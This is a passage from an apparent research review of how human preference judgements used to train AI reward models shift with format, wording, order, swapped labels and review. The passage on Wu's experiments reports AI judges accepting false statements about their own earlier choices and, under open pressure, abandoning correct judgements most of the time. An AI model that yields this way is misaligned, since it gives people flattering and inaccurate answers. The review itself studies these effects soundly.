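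The unstable groups are also hard to interpret, because different causes can produce the same pattern of choices. Their preferences might still be forming, in which case more questions would help. They might think that every kidney decision deserves a fresh look at all the facts, and accept some inconsistency as a result. Or many of them might not have been paying much attention.

Interviews can show reasoning that choices alone don't reveal. Six of the seven researchers had earlier asked people to explain their kidney decisions, in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). Four participants changed their minds about whether a fact was relevant while reasoning about it. Two of them revised their view of dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another had said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, but then used working hours as a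 sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. In a dataset of choices, this change would appear only as a larger weight on working hours, and it would look the same if the person had carelessly started relying on that number. However, being asked for a reason may have prompted some of the changes.

The kidney study covers a short period and a particular kind of decision. Participants who completed all five sessions did so in a little over eight days (about 201 hours), and views may change more over months. They were also lay people deciding about hypothetical patients. A transplant doctor with an established policy might change their answers less often, and someone judging a chatbot's tone might change theirs for reasons that don't arise in decisions about kidney patients.

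Methods for training on changing preferences already exist, but each depends on an assumption about why people's answers change. Some give the latest answers more weight, which suits a person who has gradually worked out what they think. If the person has instead lost interest, the same method would give the most weight to their least considered answers. Other methods treat changed answers as noise and try to keep them from affecting the model, which would discard considered changes along with careless ones. Developers would therefore need a way to tell why answers changed before choosing a method, and would still have to decide whether the person's earlier or later preferences should count.

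## How the way of asking changes the answer

Participants in the kidney study answered the same question in the same form every time. People's answers can also change because the form changes, for example when they rate two responses separately instead of choosing between them. This makes any comparison of first and reconsidered judgements harder, since a developer who shows annotators their earlier answers is also asking in a new way.

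### Choosing, pricing and rating

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people's choices between bets often contradicted the prices they put on those bets. Suppose one bet almost always wins $4 and another wins $16 a quarter of the time. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. A common explanation is that a price is a sum of money, so setting one draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning.

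People often choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. This is called a preference reversal, and random error doesn't explain it well. If people made slips equally often in both tasks, they would choose the riskier bet and price the safer one higher about as often, but most reversals go the other way. No single score per bet can fit both the choices and the prices, and collecting more answers in either format won't change that. A reward model trained on the choices would rank the safer bet first and one trained on the prices would rank the riskier bet first, though each could predict its own data well.

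Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, looked for a similar conflict in judgements of 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. One group of annotators rated each response on its own from 1 to 7. Another group saw both responses together and chose the better one or called them equal. When the researchers counted the higher-rated response in each pair as the preferred one, the two formats disagreed on 59% of pairs.

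| Ratings compared with choices | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same response preferred in both | 27.3% |
| Equal in both | 13.3% |
| Equal in one, a preference in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite responses preferred | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreements involve a tie in one format, which is a much milder conflict than the one between choosing and pricing bets. On a seven-point scale, two responses can both deserve a 5 even though one is slightly better. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) supports this reading. Its annotators' preferences closely followed the difference between the two responses' helpfulness ratings (a correlation of 0.90), but they still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings. Choosing revealed distinctions that the ratings had hidden, but it didn't generally overturn the ratings.

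The 59% is a poor estimate of how often one person would contradict themselves, because 13 annotators did the rating and another 13 did the choosing, so it also includes differences between people. Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's choices with the majority of three others who used the same format. They gave half a point when only one side had answered "equal", and agreement came to 62.7%. Scored the same way, agreement between the ratings and the choices is 40.6 + 45.0/2, or about 63%. In this rough comparison, changing both the format and the people produced about as much disagreement as changing the people alone. Format may still have had an effect, since the ratings and choices were each pooled from three people, and two pooled answers should agree more often than a pooled answer and an individual's.

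The same AI judge can answer in both formats, so differences between people don't affect the comparison. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found widespread inconsistency between AI judges' scores for single responses and their choices between two responses. But *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) points out that a developer who replaces people with AI judges needs to know whether people or AI judges are less consistent, and leaves that comparison to future work.

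Some of the annotators' explanations suggest that format changes what people pay attention to. In one case, annotators who chose between two responses preferred the dense one because the other was dull. Those who rated the responses marked the dense one down for its density and for not following the instructions, and gave the dull one an average score. Bansal and colleagues describe the opposite tendency in their abstract, with raters favouring dense responses and choosers favouring accuracy, so the direction of the effect probably varies from case to case.

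They also showed that format can affect which reward model seems better. They trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses. When people compared these responses with those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003, the choice-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time and the ratings-trained model's won 39.2%, compared with 33.9% for a random Alpaca response. When people rated the responses separately, the choice-trained model lost its advantage, improving the win rate by 4.3 points compared with 5 for the ratings-trained model. These systems are long out of date, but a developer today could still think a reward model is better only because it was trained and tested in the same format.

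### Wording, order and purpose

Limited recent evidence suggests that wording affects people's ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports a survey in which 15 people rated the harmfulness of two prompts, each in two versions with the same meaning. Rewording a prompt shifted its average rating by 17.7 points out of 100 across the two pairs, though the shift was statistically significant for only one of them. Because the group's average moved, changes in individual ratings can't simply have cancelled out. Two pairs of prompts are too few to show how often rewording has this effect, and the participants weren't choosing between responses.

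The order of the options can affect what people choose, even when the options are identical. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

Order seems to matter less in comparisons of chatbot responses, at least on average. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators favoured the second response by 5.1 percentage points, though this may be because stronger models wrote more of the second responses. In the data behind *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), where the order was randomised, people chose the second response almost exactly half the time. With an even split, the pooled data won't teach a reward model to favour either position. Individual annotators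 can still have position biases, since those who favour the first response can balance those who favour the second.

The three AI judges in the same paper were less balanced. All of them favoured the second response, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. Other details of the presentation can also change AI judges' choices. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026), judges compared pairs of humorous texts and were told which text in each pair readers had supposedly endorsed. Reversing only that claim changed one judge's choice in 40% of pairs.

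People may also answer differently if they know what the answers are for. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool found in experiments that people often adjust their behaviour when they believe it will train an AI system, and sometimes override their own judgement to teach it a norm they want it to follow. An annotator might prefer a blunt reply herself but choose the kind one because she thinks a chatbot should be kind. Her choice is a considered answer about how a chatbot should reply rather than which reply she prefers, and the dataset doesn't record which question she had in mind. Lambert lists the effects of the interface and of repetitive labelling among the open questions about preference data.

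### Choice blindness

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives developers grounds for caution about treating an annotator's sensible reason for a choice as evidence of a real preference. Its experiment adapts one that Petter Johansson and colleagues published in 2005. They asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the other one. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for choices they hadn't made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

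Wu recruited 50 people online. Each read 20 prompts from a dataset that Anthropic had published for training chatbots, saw two responses to each prompt side by side, and chose the better one. After ten of the choices, a new page showed a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. Four of these ten pages showed the response the participant had rejected. These pages didn't show the other response or the labels A and B, so participants had to rely on memory.

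One prompt asked why Lucifer is known as the morning star. A participant chose a response that explained the link with Venus, but the next page showed a different response, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised this second response for giving specific and accurate information.

AI raters sorted the 200 justifications written after swaps, and Wu reports that all of the classifications were manually verified.

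| Justification | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 18 (9%) | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Matched the response originally chosen | 69 (34.5%) | Praised details about Columbus that the displayed response lacked |
| Matched the displayed response | 42 (21%) | Praised a list of steps that only the displayed response had |
| Too vague to match either | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |

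The headline figure of 91% of swaps undetected includes every swap where the justification didn't explicitly object, so it groups together very different behaviour. The 42 combinations of person and page in the third row are the clear cases of someone defending a response they had rejected. The 69 in the second row look more like people remembering why they chose the original response and writing that down, perhaps without rereading the page. Of the 111 undetected swaps where the justification matched one of the responses, 62% matched the original.

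Some participants may also have noticed a swap and said nothing. Nine people who never objected during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Because the page required a written reason, someone who suspected a fault in the website might have found it easier to give a reason than to complain. All 18 objections came from 11 people, a small part of the sample. Wu's 95% confidence interval for undetected swaps, 86% to 94%, is probably too narrow because it seems to treat the 200 trials as independent.

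Wu concludes that the training signal depends on the context of the question in ways that annotators can't detect, but the swaps came after participants had chosen. A participant who chose the better explanation of the morning star had already produced a sound label, and her later praise of the wrong response didn't change it. Ordinary annotation involves no swaps, and many tasks don't require a reason. Participants also had no chance to choose again, so the experiment can't show whether those who defended the displayed response had weaker preferences to begin with.

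The experiment does show that annotators can't be relied on to catch recording errors. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half the examples, and researchers found the bug only by manual inspection, months after the release. The experiment also gives reason for caution about asking people to explain their answers, since a fluent explanation may refer to the response on the screen and have little to do with why the person chose as they did.

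Earlier experiments suggest that a false record can also change people's later choices. In 2014, Johansson and colleagues found that people who were led to believe they had chosen a face they had actually rejected were more likely to choose it later. In a 2013 study, Lars Hall and colleagues secretly reversed people's answers to political questions, which shifted their voting intentions. If the same happens with chatbot responses, showing an annotator an incorrect record of her earlier answer during a review session could create a new preference, which she would sincerely report as her own. Researchers could test for this with deliberate swaps. Even a correct record might make people more attached to their earlier choices.

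Wu also tested fifteen AI judges from eight providers, all now older models. Each judge compared 200 pairs and explained its choices, and Wu then calmly told it that it had chosen the other response. Nine of the fifteen accepted this false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33% of the time. The judges had an advantage over the human participants because their original answers were still in the conversation. When Wu removed the reasoning and left only the choice, acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen, with the largest rise in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Open pressure had a stronger effect. When Wu correctly stated the judge's choice but said that the other response was much better and that it should reconsider, the median judge gave in 91% of the time. AI judges are therefore unpromising for checking whether people reconsidered for good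 reasons, at least when the prompt hints at the desired answer.

### What swapped labels do to a reward model

In the third part of his study, Wu tested how much damage wrong labels would do if they did enter the data. He trained reward models on Anthropic's 160,800 comparisons after swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of rows. He used two models that are very small by current standards, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). He then measured the reward margin, which is the average of r_chosen − r_rejected on held-out comparisons.

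He estimated that the smaller model's margin halved when 16% of labels were wrong, and the larger model's when 33% were. Accuracy, the share of held-out pairs for which the reward model scored the chosen response higher, fell much more slowly. In the smaller model it dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%, before falling to chance at 50%. A developer who monitors only accuracy could easily miss a swap rate of 10%.

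Randomly swapped labels, like answers given by coin toss, shrink the gaps between scores without reversing them. Swapping 16.3% of labels reduces an 88% preference for response A to about 76%, and the fitted gap from 2 to about 1.1. A still ranks first, so accuracy barely changes. A developer can compensate for the smaller gap by lowering the penalty β, because halving every reward has the same effect on the best solution as doubling β in the objective used to train the language model.

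But real reward models don't shrink every gap evenly. Swapping 10% of the labels reversed the smaller model's preference on 11% of the held-out pairs. Most of these reversals don't show up in the accuracy figure, because some corrected earlier errors and so offset new ones. Wu also used the models trained on swapped labels to pick the best of up to 64 responses, then scored their picks with the model trained on the original labels. These scores fell as more labels were swapped, and at 50% the picks were no better than random. Yet each of the models trained on swapped labels gave its own picks higher scores when it had more responses to choose from. Swapping 50% of the labels, which makes them random, also left a preference for longer responses, with a rank correlation of 0.39 between length and score.

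The effect of swapped labels also depends on which pairs are swapped. In two further tests, Wu swapped 30% of labels, once among the pairs with the widest reward margins and once among those with the narrowest. Swapping the wide-margin pairs reversed the smaller model's preference on 23% of held-out pairs, and swapping the narrow-margin pairs reversed it on 40%. This is a concern because annotators may make most of their errors on close comparisons, just as participants in the kidney study changed their answers most often on difficult cases. The AI judges accepted false statements more often when their preference was weak, though Wu doesn't report a similar breakdown for people.

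The 91% from the human experiment is the share of deliberate swaps that people let pass. Neither it nor the other swap rates estimate how many labels are wrong in practice, so a developer can't use the 91% as the error rate in the results for corrupted labels.

### Asking so that the answers fit

Developers can also change the form of a question on purpose. Every method of learning from preferences assumes some rule by which people turn what they value into choices. If people follow a different rule, the method will infer the wrong values from their answers. The usual remedy is a more realistic model of how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to change how people answer, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*.

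Their participants compared short paths taken by a vehicle on a grid. The researchers taught them the scoring first, so everyone knew what counted as good. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, each move on an ordinary road cost 1, and a coin on the road added 1. The experiments mainly compared two rules for judging a path:

partial return = points earned along the path

regret = best total possible from the start − (points earned along the path + best total still possible from its end)

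Partial return counts only what happened on the path. Regret also counts the position the vehicle ends up in, so it measures how much worse the driver's decisions were than the best available ones.

Suppose the destination is four moves away and each coin can be collected once. One path heads straight for the destination and stops one move short. Its score so far is −3 and it can still gain 49, for the best possible total of 46. The other path goes three moves in the wrong direction and collects two coins. Its score so far is higher, at −1, but the destination is now seven moves away, so it can gain at most 43 more, for a total of 42.

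| Path | Partial return | Best final total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the destination | −3 | 46 | 0 |
| Away, collecting two coins | −1 | 42 | 4 |

Under the partial-return rule, people would prefer the coin path with probability σ(−1 − (−3)), or about 88%. Under the regret rule, they would prefer the direct path with probability σ(4 − 0), or about 98%. Most people would presumably choose the direct path. A method that assumes partial return would then infer that the three moves on the direct path earned more points than the three that collected coins, and would learn the wrong rewards.

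Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed one part of the procedure at a time. For each change, they tested whether the target rule predicted people's choices better than it did in a control group, and whether rewards learned from those choices more often led to near-optimal driving. They counted driving as near-optimal if it achieved at least 90% of the possible improvement over moving at random.

| What the researchers changed | People in the group | Did choices move towards the rule? | Learned rewards |
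|---|---|---|---|
| Showed partial return on screen | 39 | Yes | Better |
| Showed regret on screen | 43 | Yes | Better |
| Taught partial return | 10 | Yes | Worse |
| Taught regret | 10 | Yes | Better |
| Taught partial return, then switched games | 10 | Yes | Better |
| Taught regret, then switched games | 10 | No clear change | Better |
| Asked which path had better immediate outcomes | 9 | Slightly | Better |
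| Asked which path reflected better decision-making | 9 | Not significantly | Better |

In the first experiment, participants saw numbers beside each path, and nobody told them to use these numbers. Their choices still moved towards whichever rule the displayed numbers were based on. This shows how easily an interface can lead people to judge by a particular quantity, but the method isn't practical, because a developer who could calculate these numbers would already know the rewards.

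The teaching experiment was more forceful. Participants learned to calculate partial return or regret, practised on 12 pairs with feedback, and then judged 50 new pairs. The final question also changed. The control group was asked which path they preferred, while the partial-return group was asked which path had the highest "score so far", so it is unsurprising that their answers fitted that rule better.

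When participants learned a rule in the delivery game and then judged paths in a space game with different rewards, only the partial return rule carried over. The researchers suspect that calculating regret in an unfamiliar game was too tiring. People taught regret reported more difficulty focusing than those taught partial return, even though they agreed with their rule more often. Teaching regret also had less room to change choices, because the control group already tended to choose by regret.

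Changing only the question had the smallest effect on choices. In a further experiment, tunnels moved the vehicle to random places, so a good decision could have a bad result. Two new groups of ten answered different questions about the paths. The question about decision-making did not significantly shift choices towards regret, which measures the quality of the decisions. The other question asked which path people would "prefer to start with". It was meant to make them consider the outcome the vehicle had actually reached, including luck, but it significantly shifted their choices towards regret. Rewards learned from these answers were still better than those learned from the control group's.

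The results come from small groups of people who had understood a complicated game. In the first question experiment, the researchers excluded 33 of 60 participants for poor comprehension or inattention. In the teaching experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from both the control group and the partial-return group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining participants may have differed in more than what they had learned. The significance tests compared individual choices, several hundred of which came from only nine or ten people per group, so they may overstate how reliable the smaller effects are.

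### Does a better fit measure preferences better?

The researchers knew the true rewards in the delivery game, so they could check whether a closer fit between people's choices and the rule came with better learned rewards. It usually did, but the people taught partial return were a clear exception. Their choices followed the rule closely, yet the rewards learned from them led to worse driving than those learned from the control group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write in their conclusion that all the training interventions improved the learned rewards, which contradicts their own results for this group.

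They attribute the failure to a known weakness of partial return. If a method adds 2 points to the reward for every move, two paths of three moves both gain 6 points, and the difference between them stays the same. Comparisons of equally long paths therefore can't show whether a move loses 1 point or earns 1. But a vehicle that earns a point for every move can keep increasing its reward by driving on and never reaching its destination. Only 72 of the 500 pairs compared paths that could differ in length, and only those pairs could reveal the mistake. People had answered the question correctly, but their answers didn't contain all the information the method needed.

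Participants also noticed a problem with the partial return rule. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people taught this rule rated it 4.2 on average, while those taught regret rated theirs 6.3. People could apply partial return consistently without believing that it always picked the better path.

Chatbot responses usually have no known reward to check an annotator's answers against. Suppose a developer teaches the annotator from the loan example to choose whichever response is longest. Her answers will pass every test of consistency and fit, even though she would rather receive the short, kind response. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their interventions don't change people's underlying rewards, only how people express them. That is plausible in a game whose scoring everyone has just learned, but when people form a preference while answering, they may have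 no underlying reward separate from the answer they give.

Teaching annotators a rule can still be legitimate. A company may want its chatbot to put accuracy before charm regardless of what annotators prefer, and it can write instructions that tell them to judge that way. Their answers then measure how well they applied the company's policy, so the company shouldn't present them as evidence of what people prefer.

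The example of partial return and regret also shows that two questions can produce conflicting answers without either answer being wrong. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the example of a lottery. Partial return captures the fact that winning is better than losing, while regret captures the fact that buying a ticket is a bad decision. A method that learned from both would have more information than one that learned from only one of them. Similarly, the annotator might pick the kind response when asked which she would rather receive, and the blunt one when asked which gives better advice about lending money to a brother. A developer could use both answers, but would have to record which question each one answered.

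## What people change when shown their own inconsistencies

When someone gives conflicting answers to a question asked in two ways, a developer can show her both answers and ask which should stand. Her reply is a reconsidered judgement, whether or not she changes anything, provided that she can see her earlier answers, may keep or change each one, and has learned nothing new about the options.

When the annotator in the loan example returned after two weeks, she answered the same question again without seeing her earlier choice. If she had learned that the brother gambled away the last loan and switched to the blunt response, she would have been answering a different question. Argument can also change an answer. In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon had business executives read arguments for and against several rules of consistent choice, discussed the rules with them for about half an hour, and then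 let them revise their decisions. Pointing out a contradiction is close to arguing, because it implies that something needs fixing.

### One retirement plan in two forms

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (working paper, 2020, revised 2021), Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball tried such a review on 596 Cornell University students. The students made imaginary investments that would determine how much they could spend each year from age 65. They received $40.25 per session whatever they chose.

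All the questions came from one decision tree. At 35, the investor chooses between A, a guaranteed income, and B, a risky investment that has an even chance of going well or badly. Anyone who took B chooses again at 50, between E and F if it went well and between C and D if it went badly. In one of the ten sets of amounts, the yearly incomes were:

- A: $100,000 for certain
- E: $150,000 for certain; F: an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000
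- C: $72,000 for certain; D: an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000

Economists call any option whose outcome depends on chance a lottery, and one with several stages of chance a compound lottery. Plans BDE and BDF are compound lotteries that differ only in what the investor does if B goes well. Multiplying the probabilities along each branch turns either plan into a simple lottery, which has only one stage.

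| Yearly income | Chance under BDE | Chance under BDF |
|---|---|---|
| $225,000 | 0% | 25% |
| $150,000 | 50% | 0% |
| $108,000 | 25% | 50% |
| $52,000 | 25% | 25% |

The students chose between two plans, BDE and BDF, once with the stages drawn out and once with only the final chances shown. Each plan gives the same chance of each income in both forms, so an axiom called Reduction of Compound Lotteries requires the same choice both times. But 25% of students chose one of the plans when they saw the stages, and 43% chose it when they saw only the final chances, so at least 18% contradicted themselves. Across all ten comparisons of this kind, students who later returned for a second session gave conflicting answers 26.1% of the time, about half the rate expected from random choices.

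Benjamin and colleagues tested five other axioms that require the same choice in two formats, as well as transitivity. They split the standard theory into these small rules so that students could judge each one without an explanation or defence of it.

### How the review worked

After the students had made all their choices, the computer showed them each pair of choices that broke an axiom. The students then said whether the two situations were different enough for different choices to make sense, or whether the choices should be the same. Those who wanted different choices kept their answers. The others said which choice better represented their preference, and they could still keep both answers or swap both.

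When a student's choices formed a cycle, the computer listed the options and invited the student to rank them or tick a box to decline. The researchers tried not to suggest that cycles were wrong. Before the students made their first choices, the researchers had described a game-show winner whose preferences among three piles of prizes formed a cycle. More than half of the returning students said they could imagine feeling that way.

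Students reviewed their conflicts, then their cycles, and then repeated both steps. They also saw a random quarter of the pairs that already agreed, mixed in with the conflicts and with the same question about whether the choices should match. These pairs were a placebo to show how often people change their answers just because they are invited to.

### What changed

The researchers invited 275 of the students back after two to four weeks, and 237 came. They made and reviewed all the choices again, most with new amounts of money. The table shows these 237 students' conflicts as a percentage of those possible.

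| Axiom | First session: start | First session: end | Second session: start | Second session: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction of Compound Lotteries | 26.1% | 10.4% | 18.3% | 8.9% |
| Irrelevance of Counterfactual Choices | 13.9% | 17.2% | 11.8% | 14.2% |
| All six axioms that compare formats | 22.4% | 11.0% | 15.1% | 8.4% |

Conflicts increased again between sessions but stayed below their original level. Benjamin and colleagues think the students had learned to try harder to avoid them. Memory is an unlikely explanation, because students who faced new amounts also improved.

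Students compared each pair of the five plans in three formats. The share of formats containing a cycle fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. Coin tosses would produce a cycle in 88% of formats, because only 120 of the 1,024 possible sets of ten choices fit a ranking. Some of the fall was automatic, since agreeing to rank the options removed the cycle whatever the order, and students agreed 72.9% of the time. The average number of formats with a cycle, out of three, fell from 1.1 at the start to 0.1 at the end of the first session, then rose to 0.8 when students chose afresh in the second session.

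The number of conflicts between formats can also fall without anyone working out what they prefer. Suppose a student chooses BDE from the full decision tree, but BDF both as a compound lottery and as a simple one. She agrees that her first two answers should match and tosses a coin to decide which to change. Changing the first leaves no conflict and changing the second leaves one, so on average the coin toss halves her conflicts. Random revisions can therefore reduce conflicts if people always make the two answers match, although Benjamin and colleagues take the overall fall as a sign that students weren't revising at random.

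Their comparison of the two sessions is better evidence. Students' initial answers agreed across sessions 68.1% of the time and their final answers 72.2%, while chance would give 49.2%. Among students who faced the same amounts both times, agreement rose from 72.5% to 77.7%. If students had settled conflicts by coin toss, agreement should not have risen. The revisions seem to have moved people slightly towards preferences that lasted for a few weeks.

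### Conflicting pairs and placebo pairs

The returning students revised conflicting answers so that they agreed 46.0% of the time, but revised consistent answers so that they conflicted only 1.9% of the time.

The second figure rules out the simple explanation that the review just made people answer again. Suppose a student chooses one plan 85% of the time. Two of her answers will conflict with probability 2 × 0.85 × 0.15, or about 26%, close to the initial rate for compound lotteries. If she had answered every pair afresh during the review, about 26% of her matching pairs would have become conflicts.

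A demand effect is harder to exclude. A student who thinks the researchers want matching answers will change the ones that conflict and leave the rest alone, which is the pattern Benjamin and colleagues found. The wording on the screen may have encouraged this by joining conflicting choices with "but", which they say they would now replace with "and". They also kept each plan's letters the same across formats, so a student could match the letters without thinking about the money.

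Students left more than half of the conflicts unchanged. In 0.6% of revisions and 2.6% of refusals to revise, they said they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted, though people may not notice or admit such an influence. The experiment had no control group that answered the conflicting questions again without learning that they conflicted, so we don't know how many conflicts would have disappeared anyway.

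The students' other reasons can also be read in more than one way. After revising, they said 45.7% of the time that they had made a mistake at first, and 38.4% of the time that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both reasons as support for the axiom. The first suggests that the student already had a preference and failed to express it. The second is at least as consistent with the student constructing a preference while answering the questions, and a longer or differently ordered set might have led the student to want something else.

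Students who kept conflicting answers said 56.8% of the time that the situations really were different, and 24.9% of the time that some options were equally good. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that most violations were mistakes. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, where they classify roughly 70% of the clear-cut violations in their own experiment as intentional.

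### Less noise and riskier choices

Benjamin and colleagues also estimated how much of the change came from steadier answers and how much from a different attitude to risk. Their model gives each person a level of risk aversion, a number that is higher for people who give up more expected income to avoid risk. Each question has a cut-off, the level at which someone would find the two options equally good. A person chooses the safer option if

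log(risk aversion) + random error ≥ log(cut-off).

The estimated variance of the error fell by about 70% between the first choices and the end of the second session, so the typical error roughly halved. Average risk aversion did not change systematically. These estimates rest on the assumption that everyone's real preferences obey the axioms and that every departure is an error. They therefore show how much the departures shrank, but not whether they were errors.

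Students' revisions leaned towards the riskier option, but a drop in random error can explain this without any change in their attitude to risk. The average student's estimated risk aversion was about 0.67, well below the lowest cut-off of 1.58, so she prefers the riskier option in every question and chooses the safer one only by mistake. By the model's estimates, she would make this mistake on the question with the lowest cut-off about 37% of the time at the start and 26% at the end.

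The same change would widen the score gap in a Bradley–Terry reward model from about 0.5 to 1.0. A developer who saw a majority grow after a review therefore couldn't conclude that people liked the winning response more, because they might only have become more consistent in choosing it. In the retirement study, this explanation holds only if the model is right. The students' unusually high tolerance for risk may also have hidden a change that would appear in older people.

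### The axiom people did not move towards

The exception was Irrelevance of Counterfactual Choices, although the paper's introduction mistakenly names a different axiom. Under the correct axiom, an investor's choices at age 50 should be the same whether or not they have turned down a safe option. In one format, students chose between E and F, and between C and D, without having chosen between A and B. In another, they made a complete plan, which could include rejecting A's guaranteed $100,000 in favour of B.

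Conflicts with this axiom ended at 14.2% of those possible, about where they had started. They had room to fall, since conflicts with another axiom, which says that seeing the unused branches of the tree shouldn't change a choice, fell from 12.9% to 3.8%. If the prompts pushed students towards consistency, the lack of change on the first axiom suggests that some students had a reason to resist it. One possible reason is that an income of $52,000 may seem like a loss to someone who has given up a certain $100,000, but not to someone who never had that option.

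In 2020, Benjamin and colleagues described the exception as related to regret. Their 2021 revision instead suggests that people judge outcomes against what they could have had. One version of this idea predicts that people take more risk after rejecting A. When they tested it, about as many students became more cautious as became bolder.

The review itself may also have contributed. Students' complete plans had to match their later comparisons between whole plans as well, so changing a plan to fix one conflict could create another. Conflicts with this axiom rose during each session and fell between sessions, though neither rise was statistically significant among the returning students.

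### Students and imaginary money

About 90% of the participants were between 18 and 22, and they were choosing incomes for a retirement more than forty years away. Many had probably never thought about the question, which would make their first answers careless and easy to give up. Someone close to retirement might have firmer preferences and find fewer mistakes to correct.

With real money at stake, the students might have taken more care at first and had less to revise, or they might have resisted changes they made freely when nothing depended on them. Benjamin and colleagues have no evidence on whether the students' later investments matched their reconsidered answers. They also don't know where the revisions would have stopped, because the number of conflicts was still falling when the experiment ended.

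### Revising with more time

There is no correct amount of risk to take with a pension, so nobody could check whether the students' revised choices were better. *Fast, Then Slow* (Gaudeul and Crosetto, 2023) used a task with a correct answer, and let people revise their choices without being shown any contradiction.

Researchers have studied the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes people more likely to choose the option that beats it. For example, a driver can buy petrol at 2 litres for €3.00 or 3 litres for €4.20. The second offer is cheaper per litre, but seeing that takes a calculation. A third offer, 2 litres for €3.30, is obviously worse than the first. Adding it makes the first look like a bargain, even though the first still costs more per litre than the second. Researchers call the first offer the target, the second the competitor and the third the decoy.

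Participants had a budget to buy a fixed amount of petrol and kept whatever they didn't spend. They had 20 seconds per screen and could choose an offer at any time and switch as often as they liked. Afterwards the computer picked one of the 20 seconds at random and used the offer they had selected at that moment, or a random offer if they hadn't yet chosen. This gave them a reason to guess quickly and then improve on the guess.

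In the first experiment, with 111 people in Grenoble, participants made their first choices after about five seconds and strongly favoured the target. The target's advantage over the competitor peaked at about 25 percentage points in share of choices, after adjusting for price differences, and had almost disappeared by the end of the 20 seconds. Most of the fall came from people changing their choices, and the rest from slower participants whose first choices were more accurate. In a second experiment with 198 people, almost none of them students, the advantage fell to about a third of its peak.

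These revisions were corrections, because people moved towards the cheaper petrol and earned more as a result. But the rules may have exaggerated the early effect. Participants who hadn't chosen risked getting the decoy, so it made sense to click quickly on the target for the time being, even if they intended to do the calculation. An annotator who submits one final answer has no such reason to start with a guess.

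When the target and the competitor cost the same per litre, the effect faded in the second experiment but not in the first. People had little reason to switch after further calculation, because neither offer was cheaper. Similarly, when an annotator sees two equally good chatbot responses beside a third that is clearly worse than one of them, extra time might do little to remove the third response's influence.

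Choices about risk can also become more consistent when nobody points out a conflict. Breig and Feldman (2024), in *Revealing risky mistakes through revisions*, had people make 25 risky choices twice and then let them revise some. According to Benjamin and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of the work, an index of consistency with standard theory rose from 0.676 to 0.761, where 1 is full consistency. Some of the students' revisions in the retirement experiment might therefore have happened even if nobody had shown them a contradiction. The two experiments measure consistency differently, so comparing them can't show how many.

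## Whether inconsistent choices are mistakes

Benjamin and colleagues disagree with Herweg and colleagues about whether inconsistent choices are mistakes. The disagreement goes back to a conference in Paris in May 1952. Over lunch, the economist Maurice Allais asked the statistician Leonard Savage to make two imaginary choices between gambles. Savage's answers broke one of the axioms for rational choice that he had come to present.

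### The Allais choices

Savage described the problem in his 1954 book, *The Foundations of Statistics*, using these amounts:

- First choice: A pays $500,000 for certain. B has a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.
- Second choice: C has an 11% chance of $500,000 and otherwise pays nothing. D has a 10% chance of $2,500,000 and otherwise pays nothing.

Like many people, Savage preferred A to B and D to C. Expected utility theory, which his axioms support, doesn't allow this combination. In that theory a person gives each amount a value, u, and chooses the option with the highest average value. Choosing A over B means that

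u($500,000) > 0.10 u($2,500,000) + 0.89 u($500,000) + 0.01 u($0).

Subtracting 0.89 u($500,000) from both sides leaves

0.11 u($500,000) > 0.10 u($2,500,000) + 0.01 u($0).

Choosing D over C gives the reverse inequality after subtracting 0.89 u($0) from both sides. No values of u can satisfy both inequalities.

Savage changed his mind after imagining the gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets.

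| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

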